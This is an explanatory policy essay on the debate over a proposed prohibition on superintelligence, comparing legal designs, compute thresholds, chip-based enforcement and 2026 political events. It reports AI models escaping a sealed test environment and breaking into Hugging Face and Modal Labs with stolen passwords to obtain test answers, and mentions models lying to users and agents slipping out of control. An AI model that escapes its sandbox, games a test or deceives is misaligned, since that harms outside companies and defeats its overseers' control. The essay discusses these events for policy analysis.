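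A few months later, Ball gave better reasons for his optimism in *2023*, an essay on why he is not a "doomer". He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within ten years, but he argued that intelligence cannot replace experiments. In his view, a superintelligent AI given a map of a dry planet that was about to get rain could not work out exactly where every river would run in 50 years. An AI trying to take over the world would need money, closely guarded secrets and a great deal of trial and error, and it would keep running into human oversight. Ball wrote that he would support a ban if he thought AI could master molecular engineering overnight.

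Ball's critics replied that he had greatly overstated how capable an AI must be to be dangerous. *what if superintelligence is just weak* argues that it need only be better than people. A reader of Ball's essay added that an AI able to do every job in the economy would not have to predict rivers. This seems right, since human dictators have seized power without that ability. Ball's point about experiments is more useful as an argument about timing. If AI also has to wait for laboratory results, people have longer to notice that something is going wrong and are more likely to survive the first mistake.

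### Is a licensing regime still a ban?

Ball described Tegmark's proposal as a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark didn't object. In closing, Ball remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself.

| | The Statement | Licensing, as Tegmark described it |
|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Developing superintelligence | Mostly releasing a dangerous system |
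| Who must be persuaded | Scientists broadly | Independent experts who review a company's case |
| The public's part | Strong buy-in | None, apart from electing the lawmakers |
| Effect on superintelligence in 2025 | Nobody may develop it | No company could get approval |

The bottom row shows why Tegmark sees no contradiction. He said in the debate that nobody could yet make a safety case for superintelligence, so a regulator that required one would refuse every application. Licensing would then work as a conditional prohibition, banning superintelligence until somebody qualified for a licence.

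The other rows raise more problems for Tegmark's position. He spoke mostly about what companies must show before they release a system, but a rule that covered only release would let them build a superintelligence and keep it to themselves. Chesterman points out that licences and penalties work only if the state can compel obedience, which it might not be able to do once a superintelligence exists. Tegmark also said that nobody should be allowed to build one before people can control it. To achieve that, licensing would have to start before training.

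Tegmark's proposal no longer required the public's consent. He may have had little choice, because people who are asked whether they want a technology will raise concerns about their jobs, and Ball had just explained how such concerns lead to regulatory capture. Tegmark could answer that objection only by giving up the consent requirement, which is half of what the Statement demands.

So Ball won a real concession about the Statement as a text for legislators, but not about the principle behind it. He has also moved towards Tegmark. Frazier recalled that he and Ball had called for a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of new models. The June order's voluntary review resembles that proposal. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" while creating the framework for one.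 The remaining dispute is over whether a company should need approval, and whether that approval should come before it builds or only before it sells.

### Could the ban ever end?

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. The reader suspected that the conditions were an excuse to suppress AI "more or less forever".

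He exaggerates, because a moral panic is not the same as a lack of public support. Most people wanted cars and phones, whatever the newspapers wrote about them. The polio vaccine had scientific backing and enormous public enthusiasm in 1955. But people could see the results of the vaccine trials, and it is much harder to get agreement before anyone has built superintelligence, as the Statement requires.

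The Statement does not require a solution to alignment, the task of making AI hold to a given set of values. Ball's essay describes alignment as a "muddle through" problem that people will handle a little better each year but never solve. If he is right, a prohibition that required a solution would never be lifted. But engineers broadly agree that flying is safe, even though they have never solved the problem of plane crashes. As Ball explained, aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for evidence about turbine blades and other parts, not for proof that its plane can't crash. Scientists could reach a consensus on superintelligence in much the same way if they found the parts to test.

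Tegmark expects the ban to last a long time. He said that waiting 20 years would be "just fine" if it took that long to build superintelligence properly. Someone with an illness that a superintelligence might cure could die in that time. Tegmark thinks that controllable tools could find most of those cures. How much people would lose under the ban depends heavily on whether he is right, because if narrow tools can do nearly everything that people want from superintelligence, they would lose little even if the ban were permanent.

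The permanence objection is also hard to reconcile with the one about foreign rivals. Mowshowitz's reader expected the ban to last until a secret military project or an open one in China made it pointless. The ban could be permanent only if it were enforced well enough to stop such projects. Critics can expect either outcome, but they shouldn't count both objections against the Statement in full.

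Scientists might know how to build superintelligence safely and still fail to agree that they do, because many of them distrust the companies or because no experiment can settle the matter. The prohibition would then block something valuable for no good reason. The Statement's supporters would accept that risk because they think building an unsafe superintelligence is far worse than postponing a safe one.

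### Is superintelligence a distraction?

Other sceptics think the subject gets too much attention. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist and writer Newport traces the worry to online communities that spent years asking what would happen if a rogue AI existed. He argues that after ChatGPT appeared, many of them stopped treating superintelligence as a hypothesis and began to take it for granted.

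Newport may be right about the history, but a belief can be true even if people reached it for bad reasons. Even Ball, who opposes the ban and rejects the predictions of doom, expects machines more intelligent than people within a decade. Executives at the leading laboratories say they are trying to build such machines. In 2014, a law against superintelligence would have seemed to ban something impossible, but it no longer does.

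Gebru and her colleagues made a different complaint about the pause letter, that its subject draws attention away from present harms. This complaint could be right even if superintelligence is coming, because legislators have limited time, and the hours they spend on extinction leave fewer for chatbots that harm teenagers. Ball raised a version of this with Wiblin, fearing that early rules would concentrate on rogue AI when the real issue was the concentration of power.

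The Statement's note lists lost freedoms and economic disempowerment alongside extinction, so FLI can say it has not ignored the danger of concentrated power. But a prohibition on superintelligence would not stop a company from becoming too powerful with less capable AI. Someone who cares most about that danger, or about harm to teenagers, can sign the Statement and still be right to put most of their effort elsewhere.

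## What would such a prohibition look like in law?

Several people have written out a ban in detail. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, set out his measures in March 2025, before the Statement. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement that cites the Statement. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

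Suppose an American company used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train its latest model and now plans a run ten times larger, at 2 × 10²⁶. An operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. This measure is useful to legislators because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

### May the company start the run?

MIRI's draft would forbid the planned training run. Scher and colleagues would ban every run above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and supervision between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The planned run would use 200 times the limit. People could go on using the existing model, but training it again would be illegal because it would take 20 times the limit. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. They chose a low limit because they think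 one that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low.

Limits on training would not stop progress by themselves, because developers keep finding better algorithms that get more ability out of the same computation. The draft therefore also forbids research that advances frontier AI or makes violations harder to detect. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue, but developers could not use the halt to improve their methods for a later training run.

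Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, set his cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations, more than any developer had used at the time. He would also limit a finished system to 10²⁰ operations per second. The planned run is below his cap, so the company would have to report it but might be able to go ahead. Another tenfold increase would be illegal.

Aguirre intends the caps as a backstop against superintelligence, and relies on licences and liability to prevent AGI for now. He defines AGI as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, so a company could avoid the strictest rules by building a system that lacks one of those qualities. The developer of a weak system would only have to notify the regulator, while the developer of a very capable one would have to give numerical guarantees of safety and control before starting work. The licence would therefore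 depend on what the developer expects the new model to do.

Sanders and Casar's bill would stop the training run immediately, but perhaps only temporarily. Besides permanently banning superintelligence, it would temporarily pause "advanced AI". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, this means any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. After the pause, a company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

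| | MIRI's draft agreement | Aguirre's measures | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model (2 × 10²⁵) | May stay in use | Company must report its computation | Company needs a charter after the pause |
| Planned run (2 × 10²⁶) | Forbidden | Below the cap, but needs a licence | Forbidden during the pause, then needs a charter and a plan |
| A further tenfold increase (2 × 10²⁷) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Same as the planned run |

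The bill has no upper limit on computation. After the pause, the department could let the company train a model of any size, provided it was not a superintelligence. The bill's effect therefore depends largely on how the sponsors define "superintelligence".

### "Match or exceed" human performance

Sanders and Casar have described superintelligence in at least three ways. On 3 September 2026 Sanders wrote on X of "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond people's control, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His and Casar's official summary from the same day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is far broader. It covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September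 the sponsors had narrowed the definition to systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan's account of the bill's text.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, had tried a different description a year earlier in his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill, introduced on 29 September 2025, would have the government assess advanced systems. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the features that would get the closest attention.

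| Text | Level of performance | Breadth | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement's context note | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Sanders on X | Smarter than any human | Not given | *And* able to operate beyond human control |
| Summary of 3 September | Equal to human performance or better | A broad range | *Or* able to disempower humanity |
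| Bill of 23 September | Better than human performance | Most domains or tasks | *Or* able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| Hawley's bill | Equal to human cognition or better | Most domains | *And* autonomous for long periods, and perhaps able to modify itself to escape control |

The summary's definition may well have covered products already on sale. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that general-purpose systems like ChatGPT had "reached parity with typical humans across a wide variety of tasks". That is almost the same test as the summary's, and the models he described were at least 18 months old when Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Any AGI would meet the summary's definition, so a prosecutor could have cited his statement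 as evidence that the definition covered Astra.

The later wording is better, but as with the definition in FLI's press release, whether a system qualifies depends on who draws up the list of tasks. It also depends on which humans the system has to outperform. If the standard is an ordinary adult, a model could be illegal long before it surpassed the best specialists, which is the threshold in the Statement's note. Hawley's combination of features is harder to meet, since a chatbot that only answers questions is not autonomous, however capable it is. But his bill would only have officials evaluate such systems, so its description did not need to be precise.

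Casar drew attention to another part of the bill, on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Roll Call described this part as a ban on systems that display the characteristics, whereas Stan described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that existing models sometimes lied to their users despite their developers' efforts, so a strict ban on AI that can deceive would immediately affect much of the industry. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder rule, under which officials would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

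Vague definitions are a bigger problem in this bill than in the Statement because violators could go to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A company cannot be sure before a training run what the model will be able to do. The summary also leaves open what an executive must have known or intended to be guilty. Aguirre recommended that a prohibition use definitions "as crisp as possible" and leave the grey areas to regulators. The bill's permanent ban does not follow that advice, but its pause does, since anyone can check a run against the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

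### Finding a secret training run

If the company ignored the law, inspectors would probably notice. Aguirre's figures imply that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, the planned run would need roughly 23,000 H100s for 100 days. The chips would cost about $700 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, and they would need a building with an enormous supply of electricity.

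Scher and colleagues are more worried about smaller secret projects, including ones run by governments. They would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. A group just under that limit could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. It could not easily speed this up by hiding ten small clusters in separate buildings, because chips need very fast connections to train a large model together.

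To enforce this, governments would first have to find existing chips. The draft lists several ways to do so: supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections at short notice. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the monitored facilities to check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. For permitted medium-sized training runs, they would also check that the developer used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of illegal research.

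Research leaves fewer traces than a data centre. Scher and colleagues hope to monitor it mainly through interviews and whistleblowers, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This seems the weakest part of their plan, because a researcher can work out an algorithm on paper and a government that wanted to cheat would choose people who keep secrets.

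Aguirre would rather build the controls into the chips. Many phones already refuse to run software that their maker has not approved, and he wants AI chips to have similar locks:

- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded signal. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.
- It could refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
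- It could stop after a set number of operations unless it received fresh permission. Several authorities could share the keys, so that no single government could grant permission alone.
- It could produce a cryptographic record of the computation, code and data that went into a model.

Aguirre thinks that existing hardware is good enough for a first version and that only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate. But Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to update their chips' software, and that people could probably get round remote controls on chips whose location nobody knows. Their objections are more convincing, at least about governments, because an intelligence agency with a laboratory and several years may be able to break a lock that would stop a phone thief. Aguirre's locks would probably be enough for the company in the example, which wants to stay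 in business.

The American bill's sponsors said less about detection. Under their summary, the new agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", but the summary does not mention tracking chips or searching for undeclared runs. That omission may matter little for the best-known American laboratories, which employ thousands of people and announce their new data centres, but it would matter for a start-up that found a way to do the same work with a small cluster.

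### Who would enforce it?

MIRI's draft puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an executive council, to which they could later admit other powerful countries. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Smaller countries would have to accept decisions they had little part in. If a government broke the agreement or refused to join, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its work by unspecified "other means". That wording leaves room for sabotage and military force, and Scher and colleagues compare these means to past interventions against countries that violated arms-control agreements.

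In Aguirre's plan, national regulators would enforce the caps and licences under an agreement that included at least the United States and China. Courts would have a large role until the regulators were ready. The developer of a highly autonomous, general and capable system would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if the developer had not been careless, and everyone responsible for the product would share that liability. Executives would face criminal charges in some cases. A judge could also order a company to stop a dangerous project before it caused harm.

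That last power is essential because, as Tegmark told Ball, damages are useless against extinction. Aguirre acknowledges that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks. He includes liability because legislators could pass it quickly, while the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

The American bill has the harshest penalties. People who broke its rules could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explained as forced dissolution by the government. If someone did build a superintelligence, the agency would supervise its destruction. Chesterman's doubt about licences applies here too, since a superintelligence that had escaped its makers might be impossible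 to destroy. The threat of prison is useful only before a superintelligence is built, when it could make an executive cancel the training run.

American law would not apply in China. The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls, but the pause at home would begin without waiting for them. Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory pause on those terms. Their objection has some support from Scher and colleagues, who estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

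### When would the ban end?

The Statement would allow governments to lift the prohibition once scientists broadly agree on safety and the public strongly approves. None of the three designs uses exactly this test.

MIRI's draft comes close to the Statement's demand for scientific consensus. Its possible conditions for lifting the prohibition include an established consensus that alignment methods work, and a field of researchers who have been solving alignment problems for years. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. They leave the decision to world leaders and do not make public approval a condition.

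Another of their possible conditions is a "globally-monitored AI development project", which closely resembles the officially approved builder that Ball predicted and feared. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a separate proposal to send all frontier development through a single international body, although he thinks it would need even more political will than his own proposal. Ball was therefore right that people who design a temporary ban tend to end up exempting a builder.

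Aguirre sets no formal conditions for lifting the caps. He writes that humanity might one day choose to build controllable AGI, or even let machines run the world, but only with "deep scientific understanding" and after an inclusive global discussion. FLI put roughly the same two conditions into the Statement seven months later.

Sanders and Casar's bill sets no such conditions for superintelligence, because its ban is permanent. Building a superintelligence would remain a crime even if every AI scientist declared it safe and 90% of Americans wanted it. The bill goes further than the Statement, so signatories who would accept a safe superintelligence, such as Bengio, could reasonably oppose the bill.

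In practice the difference is smaller than it looks. No American Congress can bind the next one, so "permanent" only means the law has no expiry date. Congress could repeal it if scientists and voters changed their minds. But repeal would take a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature, and a minority could block it for years after the Statement's conditions had been met.

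The pause on advanced AI is temporary and would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That condition doesn't depend on scientific consensus either. An administration friendly to the industry could hire people quickly and write weak rules. One that disliked the law could leave posts empty and prolong the pause, perhaps without meaning to. The company in the example might wait six months or several years, depending on how fast officials worked.

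### Do cheaper methods defeat the limits?

A limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in less than three years a company could train a model as capable as the planned one with just under 10²⁵ operations, and so avoid the American bill's pause. Getting below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would take almost five years. Aguirre's cap is already higher than the planned run, and each year it would permit a model that would have needed three times the cap a year earlier.

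Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Developers have since found that a model can solve harder problems if it computes for longer while answering. A limit on training would not restrict this, though Aguirre's cap on running speed would do so in part. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, and Scher and colleagues accept that more invasive controls would be necessary if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run.

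Cheaper hardware adds to the problem by increasing the number of people who could break the rules. Aguirre cites a study finding that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls by about 30% a year. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the annual fall in the cost of reaching a given level of ability would be more than fourfold. A run that costs $100 million today would then cost a little over $1 million in three years, and thousands of organisations could afford it.

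Aguirre's proposal and that of Scher and colleagues both let regulators respond by lowering the limit. But each reduction brings more chips and more people under supervision. Eventually inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for restricting research, since the limit lasts longer if fewer people look for better algorithms. Aguirre does not propose a comparable restriction, and he admits that his caps might not be useful for very long.

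The American bill is weakest during its pause. It defines advanced AI by the amount of computation involved, so companies could apparently spend the pause improving their algorithms on smaller models, then start again from a much stronger position. The bill's permanent ban, however, does not depend on computation, so even a superintelligence that ran on a laptop would be illegal, though officials would have little chance of finding it.

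Falling costs therefore undermine these limits over years rather than weeks. A limit that holds for three to five years could still be valuable if governments used the time to develop tests of what models can do, but it would be a poor basis for a ban that has to last for decades.

### What the designers admit it would cost

Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, hurting the industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead in the technology. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to concentrate chips in known places, monitor how people use them, and track individual researchers. They also write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

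They answer the worry about authoritarian government by comparing it with what they expect without a prohibition. If a company built a superintelligence that followed orders, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument for anyone who thinks such a machine is likely to arrive soon, but someone who thinks it is a century away, or impossible, would be accepting surveillance now to avoid something that may never happen.

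Aguirre's plan would be less intrusive because it would mostly affect a few large companies and, as he describes it, officials would not need direct access to a company's data or models. He still expects complaints about privacy. He also concedes that people would wait longer for cures for diseases, which he calls "a real cost", but he thinks AI tools could provide nearly everything else people want from AGI.

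### The bill in Congress

Sanders and Casar justified their bill partly with the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying they would stop development if they could not make their systems safe, and a similar 2023 commitment from Anthropic. The sponsors argued that the recent loss of control over AI agents at several companies showed the need to turn such promises into law.

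Reports disagree about when the sponsors introduced the bill. MeriTalk gave 3 September 2026, but the senator's office called the bill "forthcoming" that day. Stan gave 23 September, when the sponsors released the full text. A member formally introduces a bill by filing it with the House or Senate, which gives it a number and usually sends it to a committee. Roll Call still described the bill as "as-yet unnumbered" on the afternoon of 23 September, and no congressional record of its number, filing date or committee has come to light. The date of formal introduction is therefore uncertain.

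Sanders introduced an earlier bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). The draft text quotes the Statement among its findings (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). So Sanders's office knew FLI's sentence well before he proposed his own ban, which left out the sentence's conditions.

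Several employees of AI companies endorsed the superintelligence bill, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", which sounds more like the Statement than a permanent prohibition.

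Some natural allies held back from supporting the prohibition. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the extinction statement, had already proposed one with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. Their bill, described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Under that bill, the company in the example could start its run tomorrow as long as it had a working off switch.

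The Sanders–Casar bill had little chance of passing in 2026. Republicans controlled Congress and had struggled to agree even on much weaker AI rules. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" the technology, would probably have vetoed a ban. Forkast noted in early September that the bill had no cosponsors and called it a legislative marker, meaning a way to stake out a position. That description seems right, although the lack of cosponsors was weak evidence for it because the sponsors had not yet released the text. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

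## What happened after the Statement?

FLI's main targets seem to have said nothing in public about the Statement on the day it appeared. O'Brien's launch-day Associated Press report contains no comment from Google, OpenAI or Meta. The companies didn't change their plans, and about two weeks later another large company announced that it also wanted to build superintelligence.

That company was Microsoft. On 6 November 2025, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) asked "what kind of AI does the world really want?" and presented Microsoft's own version as the answer. Semafor said the word "superintelligence" was sure to "raise eyebrows in the AI safety world", because hundreds of prominent people had called for a ban on the technology a month earlier. Suleyman's question sounds like the Statement's condition of public buy-in, but Microsoft announced its goal without waiting for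 the public to answer. Microsoft had probably planned its new research team well before October, so the announcement shows little more than that the Statement did not deter the company.

OpenAI published its own position the same month. It called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and wrote that nobody should deploy such a system "without being able to robustly align and control" it. This is close to the Statement's safety condition, but OpenAI applied it only to deployment, so a laboratory could still build a superintelligence and study it in private. OpenAI also thought safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. It raised this idea of a general slowdown within weeks of the Statement, long before its employees petitioned for the means to carry one out.

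The US government was less receptive. Sacks and Kratsios had dismissed the risks before the launch, and Krishnan afterwards called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. The White House then tried to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order could do little by itself, so the administration asked Congress to enact a moratorium on state AI rules. Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded in a statement that "Big Tech and their allies in the administration" were desperate to stop the states.

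The White House began to restrain the laboratories in the spring of 2026, but for a different reason. It asked Anthropic not to give more people access to Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. In June Trump issued an order on reviewing new models, and on 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to settle how the reviews would work. The result was another voluntary framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). These measures all concern who may use a finished model and when, and none restricts what a company may develop, which is the subject of the Statement.

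### FLI's campaign after October

FLI spent 2026 trying to turn the Statement's signatories into a political movement. By early March it had launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states were due to elect a US senator that November, so FLI apparently chose them to get candidates' attention. Two days after the election, Kleinman issued a statement on the Senate results titled "The pro-human movement is winning". The title alone is not evidence that the advertisements changed any votes.

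On 4 March FLI and its allies also published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which grew out of several workshops and the meeting in New Orleans. Its 33 principles fall under five headings, such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentration of power. The coalition wants AI to have no legal personhood, companies to label bots as bots, and executives to face criminal charges for certain serious harms. One of the principles is the Statement's prohibition on superintelligence.

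Many of the Statement's signatories also endorsed the Declaration, including Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio, Russell, Harris, Moore and Kim. The newcomers included Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, and Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, which supports the Signal messaging app.

The bigger change was the number of organisations. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42, including FLI's. Among them are the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Common Cause. Organisations are more useful to a campaign than celebrities because they have members, staff and people who already know how to lobby.

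These groups probably did not all join because of superintelligence. Aguirre, by then FLI's president and chief executive, introduced the Declaration by complaining that AI companies had harmed children and were about to eliminate jobs and give a few billionaires extraordinary power. He did not mention extinction. A teachers' union could agree with all his complaints without having an opinion on an intelligence explosion. In FLI's poll on the principles, 83% agreed that humanity must stay in control of AI and 77% wanted to stop companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to it, compared with 69% who supported the ban on superintelligence.

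An organisation also commits to less by endorsing principles than by supporting a bill. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the Declaration, but six months later its head, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted something "more measured" than the ban Sanders and Casar proposed.

FLI followed the Declaration with a Pro-Human Assembly in September. Its demands to governments that month were more specific than the Statement. In a response to that year's UN General Assembly, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to do four things at once:

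- require licences, so that companies must guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it;
- make AI companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if the harm is significant;
- halt work on the most dangerous abilities, above all recursive self-improvement;
- shut companies out of the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

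Recursive self-improvement means using AI to design and build the next, more capable AI with little human help. This process could start an intelligence explosion, so halting it might prevent superintelligence without anyone having to define the term. Laboratories were working towards it in 2026, which makes it easier to regulate than a machine nobody has built.

Aguirre's licensing plan would require a company to get approval before development as well as before release, which also fixes a weakness in the plan Tegmark had defended against Ball. But none of the four demands gives the public a say in when a ban should end, even though the Statement had required this less than a year earlier.

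### The breach at Hugging Face

The laboratories' own staff began to call for a slowdown in the summer of 2026, after several alarming disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. On 4 June it disclosed that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. It warned that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

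The incident that politicians mention most happened in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models found an unknown flaw, got out, and used stolen passwords and other methods to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They were looking for answers to the test. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Its agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs.

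Altman said this security breach, which OpenAI's own models had caused, was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training its models. FLI had asked for a pause in training in 2023, but no laboratory had agreed.

The breach gave campaigners a real example of AI escaping its makers' control, which the Statement's supporters did not have in 2025. Campaigners could also easily tell voters that a company's software had broken out and attacked another firm, without having to explain alignment. The breach was not the disaster FLI had warned of, since the models were not superintelligent, they had a narrow aim, and nobody died.

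### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They thought that society might need to "buy time", but that no company or country could realistically slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances.

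Such tools might include ways for one country to check that another has slowed down. The signatories wanted to be able to pause later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

| | Statement, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Prohibit superintelligence | Build the means to slow AI development |
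| When it would restrict developers | As soon as it became law | Only if governments later decided to use it |
| Main worry | Superintelligence | AI that automates AI research |
| Who decides to go ahead | Scientists and the public | Left open |
| Signatories | Anyone | Employees of AI companies |

The list had 1,224 names a day after publication and more than 1,300 by 4 August. Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Google DeepMind's head of safety, Anca Dragan, and its chief strategy officer also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Elon Musk's AI company was the obvious absentee.

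Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The staff totals are rough figures from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some employees were apparently worried about using their names even though their employers supported the petition.

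Several people involved in the argument over the Statement reappeared. Leo Gao, the OpenAI employee who had supported FLI's ban in October, signed again and compared the coming intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI who is now a researcher at Google, also signed, under the name Victoria Krakovna.

The most surprising signatory is Dean Ball, who had been the Statement's most thorough critic. By July he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he wrote that it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing AI down. He thought a slowdown could begin with the United States and China alone, without a global mechanism. Ball's new job may have made him more willing to sign something his employer supported. But the petition also avoided his main objections to the Statement, because it banned nothing and did not need to define superintelligence.

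Nate Soares, who had signed the Statement, found the petition too weak. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but complained that phrases like "emerging risks" obscured the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but thought the petition had to be vague to get so many important people to sign. Although he had signed the Statement only nine months before, he called the petition the most important open letter in years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also signed the Statement, became more optimistic about the future largely because of the petition.

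Their enthusiasm makes sense. A retired admiral's opposition to superintelligence does the laboratories little harm, but when their own chief scientists ask for ways to slow development, politicians can no longer assume that only outsiders are afraid. The 2023 extinction statement had the same effect.

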